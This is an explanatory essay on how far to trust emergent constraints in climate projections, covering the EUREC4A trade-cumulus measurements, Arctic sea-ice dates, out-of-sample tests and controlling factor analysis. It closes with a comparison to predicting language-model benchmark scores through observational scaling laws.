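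Two of the constants may explain this result. The team varied them together, and they accounted for 44% of the variation in climate sensitivity among the versions. One sets how quickly shallow clouds draw in the surrounding air, and the other sets how much air keeps rising after it has stopped being buoyant. Other modelling groups have their own convection formulas, and their models can differ in sensitivity for other reasons.

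In Klocke's comparison, the 500 versions stood in for the CMIP ensemble much as the CMIP ensemble stands in for the Earth. The team caught the false constraint by testing it on a broader ensemble, but nobody has a broader ensemble for testing a relation found in CMIP itself.

### Why ensembles disagree

A relation can be causal within every model and still not appear across the models. Three hypothetical models, each run with three settings of the same process, can illustrate this.

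| Model | X at the three settings | Y at the three settings |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Q | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| R | 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4 |

Within each model, the process raises Y by one whenever it raises X by one. If each group submits only its middle version to CMIP, the three points are (2, 3), (4, 3) and (6, 3), and the line through them is flat. This happens because other parts of the code, which stay fixed across variants of one model, shift X by different amounts in the three models. Measuring the real X would then not help estimate the real Y, even though the mechanism works in all three models.

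Klein and Hall acknowledged that the reverse also happens when variants of a single model barely change the process in question. Two groups may use convection formulas that differ in structure, and adjusting the constants in one formula cannot turn it into the other. The reverse may also happen when a second process varies so much among the variants that it hides the effect of the first.

Kamae, Shiogama and colleagues found an example of this in *Lower-tropospheric mixing as a constraint on cloud feedback in a multiparameter multiphysics ensemble* (2016). They started from two versions of one atmospheric model, combined different formulas for clouds, convection and turbulence, and varied the constants within each combination. Climate sensitivity ranged from 2.1 to 10.4 degrees. Their observable was the strength of low-level mixing, as in the constraints described earlier.

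In about half of the combinations, mixing tracked climate sensitivity well. In the others, the relation failed because thick mid-level clouds over the equatorial ocean responded so differently between versions. Kamae and colleagues conclude that mixing can constrain the feedback from low clouds but cannot account for the whole spread in climate sensitivity. Because the proposed mechanism acts through low clouds, the failures are only weak evidence against it, but they support Klein and Hall's warning about quantities that depend on several processes.

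### Replacing a formula or switching it off

A mechanism that still appears when a model's formulas are changed is less likely to be a quirk of one group's code. In *Coupling between lower-tropospheric convective mixing and low-level clouds*, Vial, Bony and colleagues (2016) ran a single vertical column of a climate model with two different convection schemes, the formulas that represent rising air and the clouds it forms. Stronger mixing reduced the amount of low cloud, but the rate of loss varied a great deal. Replacing a scheme changes many things at once, so the experiment alone can't show which of them caused a change in the result. A single column also leaves out any response from the surrounding winds.

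Webb and colleagues switched off the convection schemes in ten models. Each model simulated the recent past with observed sea temperatures and then repeated the run with the sea 4 degrees warmer, both with and without its convection scheme. If differences between the schemes caused most of the spread in cloud feedback, removing the schemes should have reduced that spread.

Turning off the convection schemes did not narrow the range of cloud feedbacks. The strongest and weakest differed by 1.07 watts per square metre per degree with the schemes on and by 1.32 with them off. However, some models became much cloudier without their schemes, and a model with twice as much cloud may lose twice as much under warming. In the most extreme case, the feedback rose from −0.05 to 0.75, but the cooling effect of the model's clouds also grew from 31.9 to 80.1 watts per square metre. Scaling the feedback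 by 31.9/80.1 reduces it to 0.30. After Webb and colleagues applied this correction to every model, the range was 0.91, only 15% narrower than with the schemes on. They call the correction very simplistic, though it brought most models' results with and without the schemes closer together.

The models also kept losing low cloud over the subtropical oceans, so their convection schemes cannot be the main reason for that loss. In the trade-wind regions, the differences between models grew slightly. The experiment could have detected an influence of the schemes there, because in the rainiest parts of the tropics the models disagreed much less than before about how clouds trap infrared radiation.

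Switching off a convection scheme does not stop convection, however, because unstable air still has to rise. The models instead moved it through their turbulence formulas and the winds on their grids. The mixing hypothesis includes mixing by those winds, so the experiment is mainly evidence against its small-scale part. Caldwell and colleagues' breakdown supports this reading, since the small-scale measure failed it and the large-scale one passed.

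### A new generation as an unplanned experiment

Modelling groups revise their formulas between CMIP generations, which amounts to an unplanned experiment. A relation that survives the revisions is indirect evidence for a mechanism, though the evidence is weaker if the models share code. For example, a correlation of 0.5 across 30 new models is well above the usual significance threshold of 0.36 for 30 independent models. But if shared code makes them equivalent to only ten independent models, the threshold is 0.63 and the correlation is not significant.

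Comparing each new model with its own predecessor would be more informative, because subtracting the old X and Y from the new ones removes whatever the two versions share. If X and Y rose together when modelling groups strengthened the process, and fell together when they weakened it, inherited code could not explain the relationship. The comparison would still not fully isolate the process, because groups tend to revise several formulas at once.

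### The drying hypothesis

Trade-wind cumuli are small, puffy clouds that form over warm oceans in the steady winds on either side of the equator. They cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Models with a high climate sensitivity tend to lose many of these clouds as the sea warms. Sherwood, Bony and Dufresne, in *Spread in model climate sensitivity traced to atmospheric convective mixing* (2014), proposed that this loss comes from the drying mechanism described earlier, in which warming makes mixing remove moisture from the low-cloud layer faster than evaporation replaces it.

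Besides the correlation, the mechanism had support from nine models that had saved enough output to show how much moisture their convection schemes removed from the air near the surface. With the sea 4 degrees warmer, this drying increased by 6% to 30%, while evaporation typically increased by 8%. The drying increased more in models with more small-scale mixing, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation with large-scale mixing was weaker, at 0.46.

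Across 43 models, the combined mixing index had a correlation of 0.68 with climate sensitivity. Estimates of the real atmosphere's mixing implied a sensitivity of about 4 degrees, with a lower limit of about 3. All 15 models with a sensitivity below 3 degrees mixed less than the observations indicated. Sherwood and colleagues warned that nature might contain feedbacks missing from every model, and they recommended testing the relation in models fine enough to resolve clouds.

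The weakest link was between drying and cloud. Sherwood and colleagues judged the drying large enough to explain the models' disagreement based on other simulations, in which researchers had changed the supply of moisture and observed how the clouds responded. The index had a correlation of 0.65 with the change in sunlight reflected by tropical clouds in the experiments with fixed sea temperatures, but only 0.25 in a set of models with interactive oceans. If the mechanism acts through low clouds, the index should predict the cloud changes at least as well as it predicts the final warming.

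*Large-eddy simulations*, which cover a small patch of ocean in enough detail to represent individual clouds, also cast doubt on the hypothesis. They show very little change in cloudiness near the base of the clouds, even with 8 degrees of warming in one study, according to the review *Mechanisms and Model Diversity of Trade-Wind Shallow Cumulus Cloud Feedbacks* (2017). The field campaign proposal *EUREC4A* (2017) called for measuring real clouds to resolve this contradiction.

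### Measuring mixing near Barbados

The campaign took place in January and February 2020. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Fairweather cumulus are here to stay after all!* describes how two aircraft worked together. A German aircraft flew at a height of about 10 kilometres in circles about 220 kilometres across, roughly the size of a grid box in a climate model. It released more than 800 dropsondes, small instruments on parachutes that radio back temperature, humidity and position as they fall. A French aircraft flew beneath it, near the base of the clouds, and scanned them sideways with radar and laser light.

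Nobody could measure the mixing over such an area directly, so Raphaela Vogel and colleagues calculated it from a budget for the layer of air beneath the clouds. Leaving out air that the wind carries in from the side, the depth of this layer, *h*, changes as

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = E + W - M.$$

Here E is entrainment, the rate at which turbulence draws warmer, drier air down into the layer. W is the average upward motion of the air across the circle, which deepens the layer because more air flows in below. M is the rate at which air leaves the layer through the clouds, and Vogel's team used it as their measure of mixing. When the depth is steady, M = E + W.

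The team calculated W from dropsonde wind measurements, and E from the heat and moisture rising off the sea and the contrast between the layer and the air above it. On average, E was 18.3 millimetres per second, W was −0.9 and M was 17.4. These averages suggest that mixing comes almost entirely from entrainment, as the drying hypothesis assumes. But W varied as much as E (their standard deviations were 6.7 and 6.4), so mixing could increase from one flight to another without any increase in entrainment.

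Clouds covered an average of 5.4% of the area near cloud base, where the relative humidity was about 86%. Each measurement used in the correlations was averaged over three circles, or about three hours.

| Quantities | Expected if mixing dries out clouds | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Entrainment and humidity | Negative | −0.47 |
| Upward motion and humidity | None needed | 0.48 |
| Mixing and humidity | Negative | −0.08 |
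| Humidity and cloud | Positive | 0.36 |
| Mixing and cloud | Negative | 0.72 |

Entrainment was correlated with drier air, as hypothesized. But upward motion was correlated with moister air, probably because the circulations gather moisture in places that are already moist. Multiplying each correlation by the variation in its flow gives −3.0 for entrainment (−0.47 × 6.4) and 3.2 for upward motion (0.48 × 6.7). These nearly cancel, so mixing as a whole had almost no relation to humidity.

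Mixing and cloud are positively correlated because the flow of air into clouds, M, equals the area of rising cloud multiplied by the speed at which the air rises. If the speed varies little, more flow means more cloud. The team calculated M without using the cloud measurements, so the result isn't circular, though it is partly expected from the definition of M. Rising clouds make up only about half of the cloud at this height. Most of the rest is the remains of old clouds, which dry air could still erode.

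For this reason the correlation between mixing and humidity tests the drying hypothesis more directly, but it is also less certain than the correlation between mixing and cloud. The campaign produced 16 three-hour periods with measurements from both aircraft, and the team left out three in which the aircraft had sampled different air. With 13 points, the measured humidity correlation of −0.08 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.5. The same calculation for mixing and cloud gives about 0.3 to 0.9, so that correlation seems to be positive, at least for that month. It stayed between 0.52 and 0.73 when the team calculated mixing differently or measured cloud with other instruments.

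### The same relations in ten models

Vogel's team then looked for these relations in the output of ten climate models for the same part of the Atlantic. Only one model had a strong positive correlation between mixing and cloud, and its relation between humidity and cloud was unrealistic. In six others, the correlation between mixing and cloud was below 0.05, and in three of those it was negative. In most of the models, the amount of cloud depended too much on humidity and too little on mixing. All ten had too little variation in W, because they don't represent the processes that produce the circulations the aircraft measured.

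The four models with the strongest feedback from trade-wind clouds all had a negative or very weak correlation between mixing and cloud. They also exaggerated how much humidity affects cloud and how much cloud varies. Models closer to the measurements tended to have a weaker feedback. The team concluded that large feedbacks from these clouds are implausible, which removes one argument for a high climate sensitivity.

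The measurements contradict the models' behaviour more clearly than they explain it. In the six models where stronger mixing did not bring more cloud, mixing also had no pronounced negative correlation with humidity. These models may therefore get the clouds wrong for a reason other than the one the drying hypothesis proposes.

The conclusion that models with a wrong relation today exaggerate the future feedback is also an inference across models, much like an emergent constraint. It rests on ten models, including two generations of the same Paris model and two of the same British one. The relations between mixing, humidity and cloud in these models were much the same over months as over three hours, which supports the inference by suggesting that the same fast processes operate on both timescales.

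### What this means for the mixing constraints

Vogel's measurements undermine the use of the constraint for the Earth, although the correlation across the 43 models still holds. Inferring a high climate sensitivity from the observed strength of mixing assumes that mixing removes cloud in nature as it does in the sensitive models. In the shared-cause equations, the real *b* may be much smaller than the models' *b*. Strong mixing in the real atmosphere would then be weak evidence about future warming.

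Neither experiments on models nor closer study of the ensemble could have settled this. A perfect-model test, in which researchers treat one model as if it were the Earth and predict it from the others, would also have missed the problem, because all ten models underestimated the circulations. A mechanism can operate in every model but fail in nature because something missing from the models counteracts it. The heart drugs described earlier failed in a similar way.

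The campaign does not refute every part of the hypothesis. It measured how clouds varied from flight to flight in today's climate, whereas Sherwood and colleagues focused mainly on the growing contrast in moisture as the climate warms. The flight circles were also far smaller than the ocean-wide overturning in their large-scale index. The campaign covered only one region in one season. However, earlier research had found that clouds near Barbados resemble those across the trade-wind belt, and conditions during the flights were close to average apart from somewhat moister air.

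Of the constraints that Caldwell and colleagues judged credible, the one based on large-scale mixing is weakened most. Those based on how low clouds respond to sea temperature are weakened less, because they use the observed behaviour of real clouds, which already includes the effect of any circulation that the models lack. However, their explanation also involves dry air from above, and it mainly concerns the cloud sheets of the eastern subtropical oceans. The campaign did not fly there, so the explanation would still have to be tested in that region.

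Later research has mostly supported Vogel's team. Vial, Albright and colleagues (2023), in *Cloud transition across the daily cycle illuminates model responses of trade cumuli to warming*, used the daily cycle as another test. Trade-wind clouds are deeper at night and shallower by day, and a model's clouds change from night to day in a similar way to how they change under global warming. Models with a realistic daily cycle tended to predict a weak feedback. The study adds a new timescale and observations from a fixed site, but like the earlier work it draws on a field campaign, and the two share several authors.

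A 2025 preprint by Galewsky and Los, *Mesoscale modulation of marine boundary layer water vapor isotopologues during EUREC4A*, checks the moisture budget differently, using water molecules that contain deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Air from higher up has less of this heavy water than vapour fresh from the sea, because much of the heavy water has already fallen as rain. Measurements from a ship in the campaign can therefore help show where the moisture near the surface came from.

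Galewsky and Los found that each millimetre per second of upward motion offset the effect of about 1.2 millimetres per second of entrainment on the share of heavy water, but the effect of only 0.3 on the total amount of vapour. This agrees with the Vogel team's finding that the circulations counteract drying, but at the surface the compensation was far from complete. The instrument's uncertainty was about 65% as large as the natural variation, so Galewsky and Los advise caution about the exact ratios. Their data come from the same few weeks of weather as the Vogel team's, so they test the explanation without repeating the campaign.

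The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology says the campaign's result increases confidence in a climate sensitivity of around 3 degrees. Warming would still be serious, but without the strong amplification that trade-wind clouds produce in the most sensitive models. This conclusion assumes that the circulations will keep supplying moisture in a warmer climate, and researchers are still trying to find out what drives them. Rain is one candidate. When it evaporates beneath a cloud, it leaves a pool of cold air that spreads out, suppressing new clouds in the middle and encouraging them at the edge. Alinaghi, Janssens and Jansson (2025), in *Warming from cold pools*, propose this as a way for the arrangement of clouds to alter the planet's energy budget.

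## Deciding how far to rely on a partly verified constraint

Six years passed between the publication of the drying hypothesis and the flights near Barbados that tested it. Governments may have to decide how to adapt to climate change sooner than that. Hall and colleagues argue that scientists should use partly verified constraints in the meantime, because ignoring them would leave out important evidence. They say each estimate must come with a statement of likelihood that reflects how far the constraint has been confirmed.

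Williamson and Sansom's method is one way to quantify this. In the invented example with five models, a measured X of 2 gave a Y of about 3.0, with a standard error of 0.2 if the Earth follows the models' line. Suppose physicists think the Earth's slope could differ from the models' slope, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Because the measurement is one unit from the middle of the models, this adds an uncertainty of 0.3 to Y, raising the standard error to √(0.2² + 0.3²), or 0.36. If they understood the mechanism well enough to reduce the slope's uncertainty to 0.1, the standard error would be 0.22. When Williamson and Sansom applied their method to published constraints on climate sensitivity, each constraint's robustness depended strongly on confidence in the physics.

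### Arctic sea ice in the IPCC's 2013 report

Hall and colleagues' main example is the date when the Arctic Ocean will lose nearly all its ice in September, the month when the ice reaches its yearly minimum. Four observables correlated with this date to varying degrees across the fifth-generation CMIP models: the ice's average extent, its volume, the size of its seasonal cycle and its recent trend. As a group, the models were biased on these four observables, mostly in the direction that delays the loss.

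The IPCC therefore selected the models that were most realistic on all four. It concluded that a nearly ice-free September before mid-century was likely in a high-emissions scenario, about two decades earlier than the average of all the models.

Nobody had analysed the mechanisms behind the four relations, worked out how the relations were connected, or found an objective way to combine them. Hall and colleagues still consider the choice to use them justified. The models had a known bias that probably mattered, and relying on their plain average could have made the problem seem less urgent than it was.

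This defence is stronger for some of the observables than for others. A model that starts with too much ice will take longer to lose it, almost by arithmetic alone. If ice shrinks by 0.1 million square kilometres a year, a model that starts with 8 million reaches 1 million in 70 years, and one that starts with 6 million reaches it in 50. The recent trend is riskier to rely on, because a few decades of unusual winds can speed up or slow the loss. The record low came in September 2012, according to Eos' *Arctic winter sea ice hits a record low again* (2026), so the IPCC made its selection just after a period of rapid decline.

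### How the sea-ice projection looks now

Later assessments have mostly agreed with the 2013 projection. Kim, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Observationally-constrained projections of an ice-free Arctic even under a low emission scenario*, summarise the IPCC's 2021 finding that, on average, the Arctic will be practically ice-free (an ice extent below 1 million square kilometres) in September near mid-century under intermediate and high emissions, but not under low emissions. Their own projections, adjusted to observations, include an ice-free Arctic under low emissions too. Sticker, Massonnet and colleagues (2025), in *Seasonality and scenario dependence of rapid Arctic sea ice loss events*, report that the sixth-generation models project at least one practically ice-free late summer by mid-century in every scenario.

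The ice has changed less than these dates might suggest. NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) ranks the 2026 minimum of 4.60 million square kilometres as joint tenth lowest in a satellite record of nearly 48 years. The 20 lowest minimums all fall in the last 20 years, but Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, finds no significant trend within that period. By contrast, CANARI (2026), a British research programme, reports that exceptionally low extents in the winters of 2025 and 2026 made the 20-year winter decline statistically significant again.

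Thoman puts today's typical September minimum at 34% below the average of the early 1980s, which implies a loss of about 0.05 million square kilometres a year. To reach 1 million by 2050, the ice would have to shrink by 0.15 million a year, nearly three times as fast. It did shrink that fast between 2001 and 2010. The ice could also fall below the threshold in a single exceptional summer, long before the average does. The 2013 projection is therefore still possible, but only if rapid loss resumes.

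Researchers have since tried other observables, with very different results. The dates below are all for high emissions.

| Observable used to adjust the models | Ice-free date before | Ice-free date after |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-ice area and volume | 2061 | About 2050 |
| Heat carried by ocean currents, alone or with area and volume | 2061 | About 2035 |
| Recent September trend in the central Arctic | 2044 | 2056 |

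The first two rows come from *Model selection shows earlier ice-free Arctic than anticipated* and the last from *Constraining the First Year of Ice‐Free Arctic*. The second paper found that the sixth-generation models generally lose ice too slowly in the shallow seas around the edge of the Arctic but too fast in the centre, where the last ice should survive, so a trend for the whole Arctic combines opposite errors. Using only the central trend moves the projected first ice-free year later, whereas the IPCC's selection moved it earlier.

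Hall and colleagues say that when two constraints on the same quantity contradict each other, scientists should regard neither as confirmed and look for the separate processes behind them. By that rule, none of these dates is confirmed. The evidence supports a broad statement such as "likely around the middle of the century if emissions are high", but not choosing 2035 over 2056.

### Why plausibility is a weak filter

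Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, object to relying on plausible explanations. They argue that because the climate system is so highly coupled, real mechanisms will explain at least part of many correlations found by searching, whether or not those mechanisms produced them. Choosing the strongest correlations therefore tends to select ones that are partly or wholly accidental, even when they have a plausible explanation.

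Suppose researchers find 100 strong correlations, of which 10 are real. They can think of a plausible mechanism for all 10 real ones and for 60 of the 90 accidental ones. Requiring a plausible mechanism therefore leaves 70 correlations and raises the share that are real only from 10% to 14%. If 8 of the 10 real correlations and 5% of the 90 accidental ones (4 or 5) would pass a predictive test, about 64% of those that pass would be real.

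Doctors needed a trial that counted deaths to discover that a plausible mechanism had misled them about the heart drugs described earlier, but nobody can run an equivalent trial on the climate of 2090.

This argument is much weaker against a verified mechanism than against a plausible one. It is easy to think of reasons why two climate variables might be related, but much harder to predict the slope and intercept of the line, as the explanation for snow did, or to trace the spread to particular formulas. Nowack and Watson-Parris want quantitative tests of prediction in addition to physical reasoning, and they expect emergent constraints to remain useful.

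### Predicting a model whose future is hidden

The perfect-model test mentioned earlier uses the simulated futures already in the archive to check whether a constraint can predict outcomes that were not used to derive it.

1. Choose one model to stand in for the Earth. Keep its simulation of the present and hide its future.
2. Fit the relation between X and Y to the other models.
3. Use the chosen model's X to predict its Y, with a range of uncertainty.
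4. Reveal the hidden Y and record the error, and whether the range included it.
5. Repeat this for every model, and compare the errors with those of a forecast that ignores X.

Applied to the five invented models, the procedure gives these results. The forecast that ignores X is the average of the other four models.

| Hidden model | Actual Y | Prediction using X | Forecast ignoring X |
|---|---|---|---|
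| A | 2.1 | 2.00 | 4.48 |
| B | 2.9 | 3.09 | 4.28 |
| C | 4.2 | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| D | 4.8 | 5.04 | 3.80 |
| E | 6.0 | 5.85 | 3.50 |

The average error is 0.19 with X and 1.5 without it, so the constraint passes. X doesn't reduce the error for Model C because Model C is in the middle of the ensemble.

Related models can make the test too easy. In the example with two lineages, hiding one model leaves two near copies of it in the ensemble, and they keep the fitted line close to the hidden point. If we hide the whole first lineage instead, the line through the remaining three models has a slope of −0.5 and predicts a Y of about 5 for an X of 1, while the hidden models have a Y of about 2. Hiding whole families of models is therefore a fairer test.

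O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework*, made the test harder by drawing the hidden futures from a newer generation of models. They took 125 simulations from the sixth CMIP generation, removed the models' names and everything after 2014, and gave the rest to five research groups. Each group predicted how temperature and rainfall in three European regions would change by 2041–2060. To do this, each used its own method to adjust projections from fifth-generation models, mostly by giving some models more weight or scaling their response.

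The adjustments generally improved projections of summer temperature and, to a lesser extent, winter temperature. They did not substantially improve rainfall projections and often made those for winter worse. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest this is because the effect of climate change on European rainfall is still small compared with natural variation, and because none of the methods directly constrains changes in the large-scale winds that largely control that rainfall.

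The methods were also overconfident in this test, with the actual summer warming often outside their predicted ranges. Of the 125 simulations, 87 came from models with a higher climate sensitivity than any in the older generation. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that substantial overconfidence can hardly appear in the simpler test, where the hidden model comes from the same ensemble as the rest. Averaging the five methods' projections helped, partly because it widened the ranges.

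O'Reilly and colleagues took these results as grounds for applying the methods to real observations of European summer temperature, but advised caution about constrained rainfall projections. A similar approach would suit emergent constraints, since a method that improves projections of one quantity can make projections of another worse.

### Controlling factor analysis

Controlling factor analysis avoids the small samples of emergent constraints by fitting a relation within each model's own history, where every month provides data. For clouds, it starts from an equation like this:

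$$\Delta C = \Theta_T\,\Delta T + \Theta_S\,\Delta S.$$

ΔC is the change in the energy the planet gains because of clouds. ΔT is the change in surface temperature, and ΔS is the change in the strength of the inversion, a layer of warm air that traps moist air beneath it and favours low clouds. ΔT and ΔS are the controlling factors, which researchers choose on physical grounds. The coefficients Θ (theta) are the sensitivities of cloud to each factor, which researchers can estimate from past monthly variations.

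Suppose a model's own history gives a Θ_T of 1.1 and a Θ_S of −1.0, and the model projects 3 degrees of warming with an increase of 0.6 in inversion strength. The equation predicts a change of 3.3 − 0.6 = 2.7 watts per square metre, or 0.9 per degree of warming. Researchers compare this with the cloud changes in the model's simulated future. If the two agree in most models, sensitivities estimated from the past seem to hold in a warmer climate, at least in models.

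The last step replaces the model's sensitivities with those estimated from satellite data. If the real Θ_T is 0.8 and Θ_S is still −1.0, the same warming and inversion change give 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 watts, or 0.6 watts per degree of warming. This model's cloud feedback was too strong because its clouds responded too much to temperature.

Nowack and Watson-Parris review a 2021 application of this method by Ceppi and Nowack, who predicted the clouds at each point on the globe from temperature and inversion strength across a surrounding region of 105 degrees of longitude by 55 degrees of latitude. (Over land they used a different measure of the air's stability.) With so many predictors, ordinary least squares would fit noise, so they used ridge regression, which keeps the sensitivities small unless the data clearly support larger ones.

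Across 52 CMIP models, the predicted global cloud feedback correlated with the actual feedback at 0.87, which leaves about a quarter of the variance between models unexplained. The study then combined the factor changes from the 52 models with four sets of sensitivities estimated from observations, which gave 208 constrained projections. It widened the resulting range to include the substantial prediction errors found when the predictions were tested against the models.

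The 208 projections all rely on the same 52 sets of projected temperature and inversion changes, so they are not 208 independent pieces of evidence. The method corrects how clouds respond to these factors but not the factors themselves, so if every model has the wrong pattern of ocean warming, the constrained feedback will be wrong too. However, sensitivities learned from real clouds reflect some processes that the models lack.

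A test of this kind can also show where the physics needs improvement. Nowack and colleagues used temperatures around the top of the lower atmosphere to predict water vapour in the stratosphere, the layer above. A straight-line relation worked for past variations but increasingly underestimated the large changes that models simulate when carbon dioxide quadruples. Because the amount of vapour that air can hold rises roughly exponentially with temperature, they predicted the logarithm of the vapour instead, which raised the correlation between predicted and actual changes from 0.80 to 0.90.

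### Errors that every model shares

Both kinds of test use simulated futures to check the result, so if all the models leave out the same process, a constraint can predict every one of them correctly and still be wrong about the Earth. *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints* (Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with two sets of very simple climate models. Each set contains 50 versions with different constants. The first set treats the ocean as a single layer, as in the one-box model described earlier, and the second adds a deep ocean.

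In the experiment, the heating from carbon dioxide rises steadily for 140 years and then stays constant for another 140. Among the single-layer models, the warming after 70 years strongly predicts the warming after 280 years, and the heat loss per degree, λ, predicts it almost perfectly. Both relations are much weaker in the models with a deep ocean, where a planet can warm slowly at first either because λ is large or because the deep water absorbs a lot of heat.

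A rough calculation shows the size of the possible error. After 140 years, the extra heating is 7 watts per square metre. Suppose the planet has warmed by 4 degrees. A single-layer model has nearly finished warming by then, so it implies that λ is about 7/4, or 1.75, and that the final warming will be only a little over 4 degrees. But if the deep ocean is absorbing 3 of the 7 watts, λ is (7 − 3)/4, or 1.0, and the final warming is 7 degrees. Someone who had only single-layer models would find a tight relation with a clear mechanism, and a perfect-model test would support it.

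Sanderson and colleagues conclude from this that a very strong relation can be a sign that the models are too simple, because models that can differ in fewer ways have fewer sources of scatter.

Real models include a deep ocean, but they may share other simplifications. One prominent constraint concerns how much carbon tropical land will release for each degree of warming. Models in one ensemble gave estimates that differed by more than a factor of four, and the highest implied a catastrophic dieback of the Amazon rainforest. The observable is how strongly the yearly growth of carbon dioxide in the air responds to temperature. Hall and colleagues report that the relation between this observable and the carbon release was equally strong in the next generation of models, so it passed their out-of-sample test.

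Sanderson and colleagues point out that many of these models use similar formulas for how warmth speeds up the release of carbon from soil. A simple function of soil temperature and plant growth can reproduce most of the models' soil carbon, but not the carbon measured in real soils. The constraint may therefore do little more than find the best setting for one shared formula. The estimate could still be right, but the relation's survival in a new generation of models is weak support for it, because those models may still use the same formula.

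A constraint is less vulnerable to shared errors when X and Y are the same quantity at different times, such as past and future warming, because an error that affects both similarly has little effect on the prediction. A constraint that uses one kind of change to predict another, such as year-to-year fluctuations to predict a century of warming, depends more on the models having the right structure.

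Modellers tune their models to the historical record, so a good match to it may show only that the tuning worked. Nowack and Watson-Parris suggest that modellers agree to tune only to data up to 2005, which would leave about two decades of observations for a fair test. The test could reveal a shared error that already affects the simulated climate, but it would miss one that matters only later.

### How recent studies limit their claims

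Some researchers respond to an uncertain mechanism by predicting something narrower. In *Emergent Constraints on Regional Cloud Feedbacks*, Lutsko, Popp and colleagues (2021) noted that constraints on climate sensitivity based on low clouds had failed in the sixth generation of models, where clouds in several regions contribute to the spread. They therefore tried to predict the cloud feedback separately in each of five latitude bands, using how clouds there vary with temperature from month to month and year to year.

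In the tropics, the relation was strong in both generations of models. The researchers combined it with 17 years of satellite data and concluded that tropical clouds probably amplify warming. They also found relations near Antarctica and in the northern midlatitudes, but each appeared in only one generation, and they had not identified the mechanisms. They called these relations promising but not robust. In the northern midlatitudes, the observed monthly relation was also outside the range of the fifth-generation models, so using it would have meant extrapolating beyond all of them.

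Boardman and colleagues had a partial theory for their constraint on the transient climate response. In simple box models, this response is proportional to recent warming, but the researchers still allowed the fitted line an intercept to absorb biases and errors in the theory. They used only the warming since 1975, when greenhouse gases dominated and the theory's assumptions are more reasonable. Their 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 degrees is only about an eighth narrower than the IPCC's range of 1.2 to 2.4. The modest gain makes the estimate more believable, because much remains uncertain about the cooling effect of aerosols.

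Sea-ice researchers have begun to check whether an adjustment changes the mechanism it is meant to preserve. Tian, Richards and Docquier (2026), in *Toward more reliable projections of an ice-free Arctic*, compared ways of correcting biased models. Simple scaling changed the ice-free date but not the inferred causes of ice loss. Machine-learning corrections could change both, so a correction that fits past ice more accurately might also give a different, possibly wrong, explanation of why the ice is melting.

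The table below matches the state of the evidence to a use that it can support.

| State of the evidence | Defensible use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong correlation with no explanation | Deciding what to study next | Misplaced tropical rain and climate sensitivity |
| Plausible but untested explanation, and models with a known bias | A broad statement of likelihood, open to revision | Arctic sea ice in the 2013 report |
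| Constraints on the same quantity that disagree | No narrowing until researchers separate the processes involved | Later dates for an ice-free September |
| Success in predicting hidden or newer models, with a partial explanation | An estimate for the tested quantity and region, widened by the test errors | European summer temperature |
| Repeated success in models that may share a doubtful formula | An estimate conditional on that formula, until measurements test it | Carbon loss from tropical land |
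| Mechanism traced in models and supported by measurements | Narrowing the projection and correcting the models | Snow and reflected sunlight |
| Measurements that contradict the mechanism | No use for the Earth without a new explanation | Small-scale mixing and trade-wind clouds |

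## Why benchmark scores correlate across language models

Evaluators can use language models' benchmark scores (X) much as climate scientists use an observable, to predict performance on an untested task or by a later model (Y). Because the target is usually another language model and not the Earth, they can often measure Y within months and check the prediction. Correct predictions are useful, but they do not explain why X and Y are correlated. If a developer trains a model in a new way, the correlation may not hold, depending on what produced it.

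### Observational scaling laws

Language models make fewer errors as developers use more computation to train them. Within a family of models, trained by the same recipe at different sizes, errors fall so smoothly that a curve fitted to the small models can predict the errors of the large ones. But every family needs its own curve, most open families include only three to five sizes, and companies often do not publish how much computation they used.

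In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided these problems with a four-step method that uses benchmark scores in place of computation.

1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Theirs covered 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, on subjects such as general knowledge, school mathematics and programming.
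2. Reduce the columns to a few principal components. The first is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, the second captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The first accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the components to accuracy on the target task, using only the weaker models.
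4. Calculate the components of a stronger model from its benchmark scores, and read its predicted accuracy off the curve.

With a single component S, the curve is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta S+\alpha)}}.$$

Suppose the fit gives β = 1.5 and α = −3. Models with an S of 0, 0.5 and 1 then have accuracies of 5%, 10% and 18%. On the same curve, a model with an S of 2 reaches 50% and one with an S of 3 reaches 82%. Someone who tested only the models with an S of 0 and 3 would see a sudden jump, although the curve is smooth.

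In the main test, Ruan and colleagues used 47 weaker models to predict the performance of 30 stronger ones. Some of the target tasks, such as unscrambling words, were known for "emergent" behaviour, which in this field means that models seem to fail up to a certain size and then abruptly succeed. The curves predicted this improvement from models that still did poorly, with much smaller errors than curves based on computation.

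The team also predicted how well GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, would perform on multi-step tasks. This result is less secure because it rests on three scores, GPT-4's and Claude 2's on one benchmark and GPT-4's on another.

Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024. By September they had checked them against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the curves for the "emergent" tasks still matched the results.

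The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. Within each model family, it rose with the logarithm of training computation, which accounted for more than 90% of its variation. The apparent general capability may therefore reflect little more than how much training a model has had.

### One ability or several

Psychologists faced a similar problem over a century ago. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, lies behind all the tests. Factor analysis, which grew out of this work, treats each score as a weighted sum of a few latent factors plus an error specific to that test:

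$$x_i = \sum_k L_{ik} f_k + e_i.$$

Here f_k is a model's standing on factor *k*, and the loading L_ik is how much that factor matters for benchmark *i*. Principal component analysis has no separate error term, so one benchmark's quirks, such as an unusual answer format, can affect the estimated capabilities.

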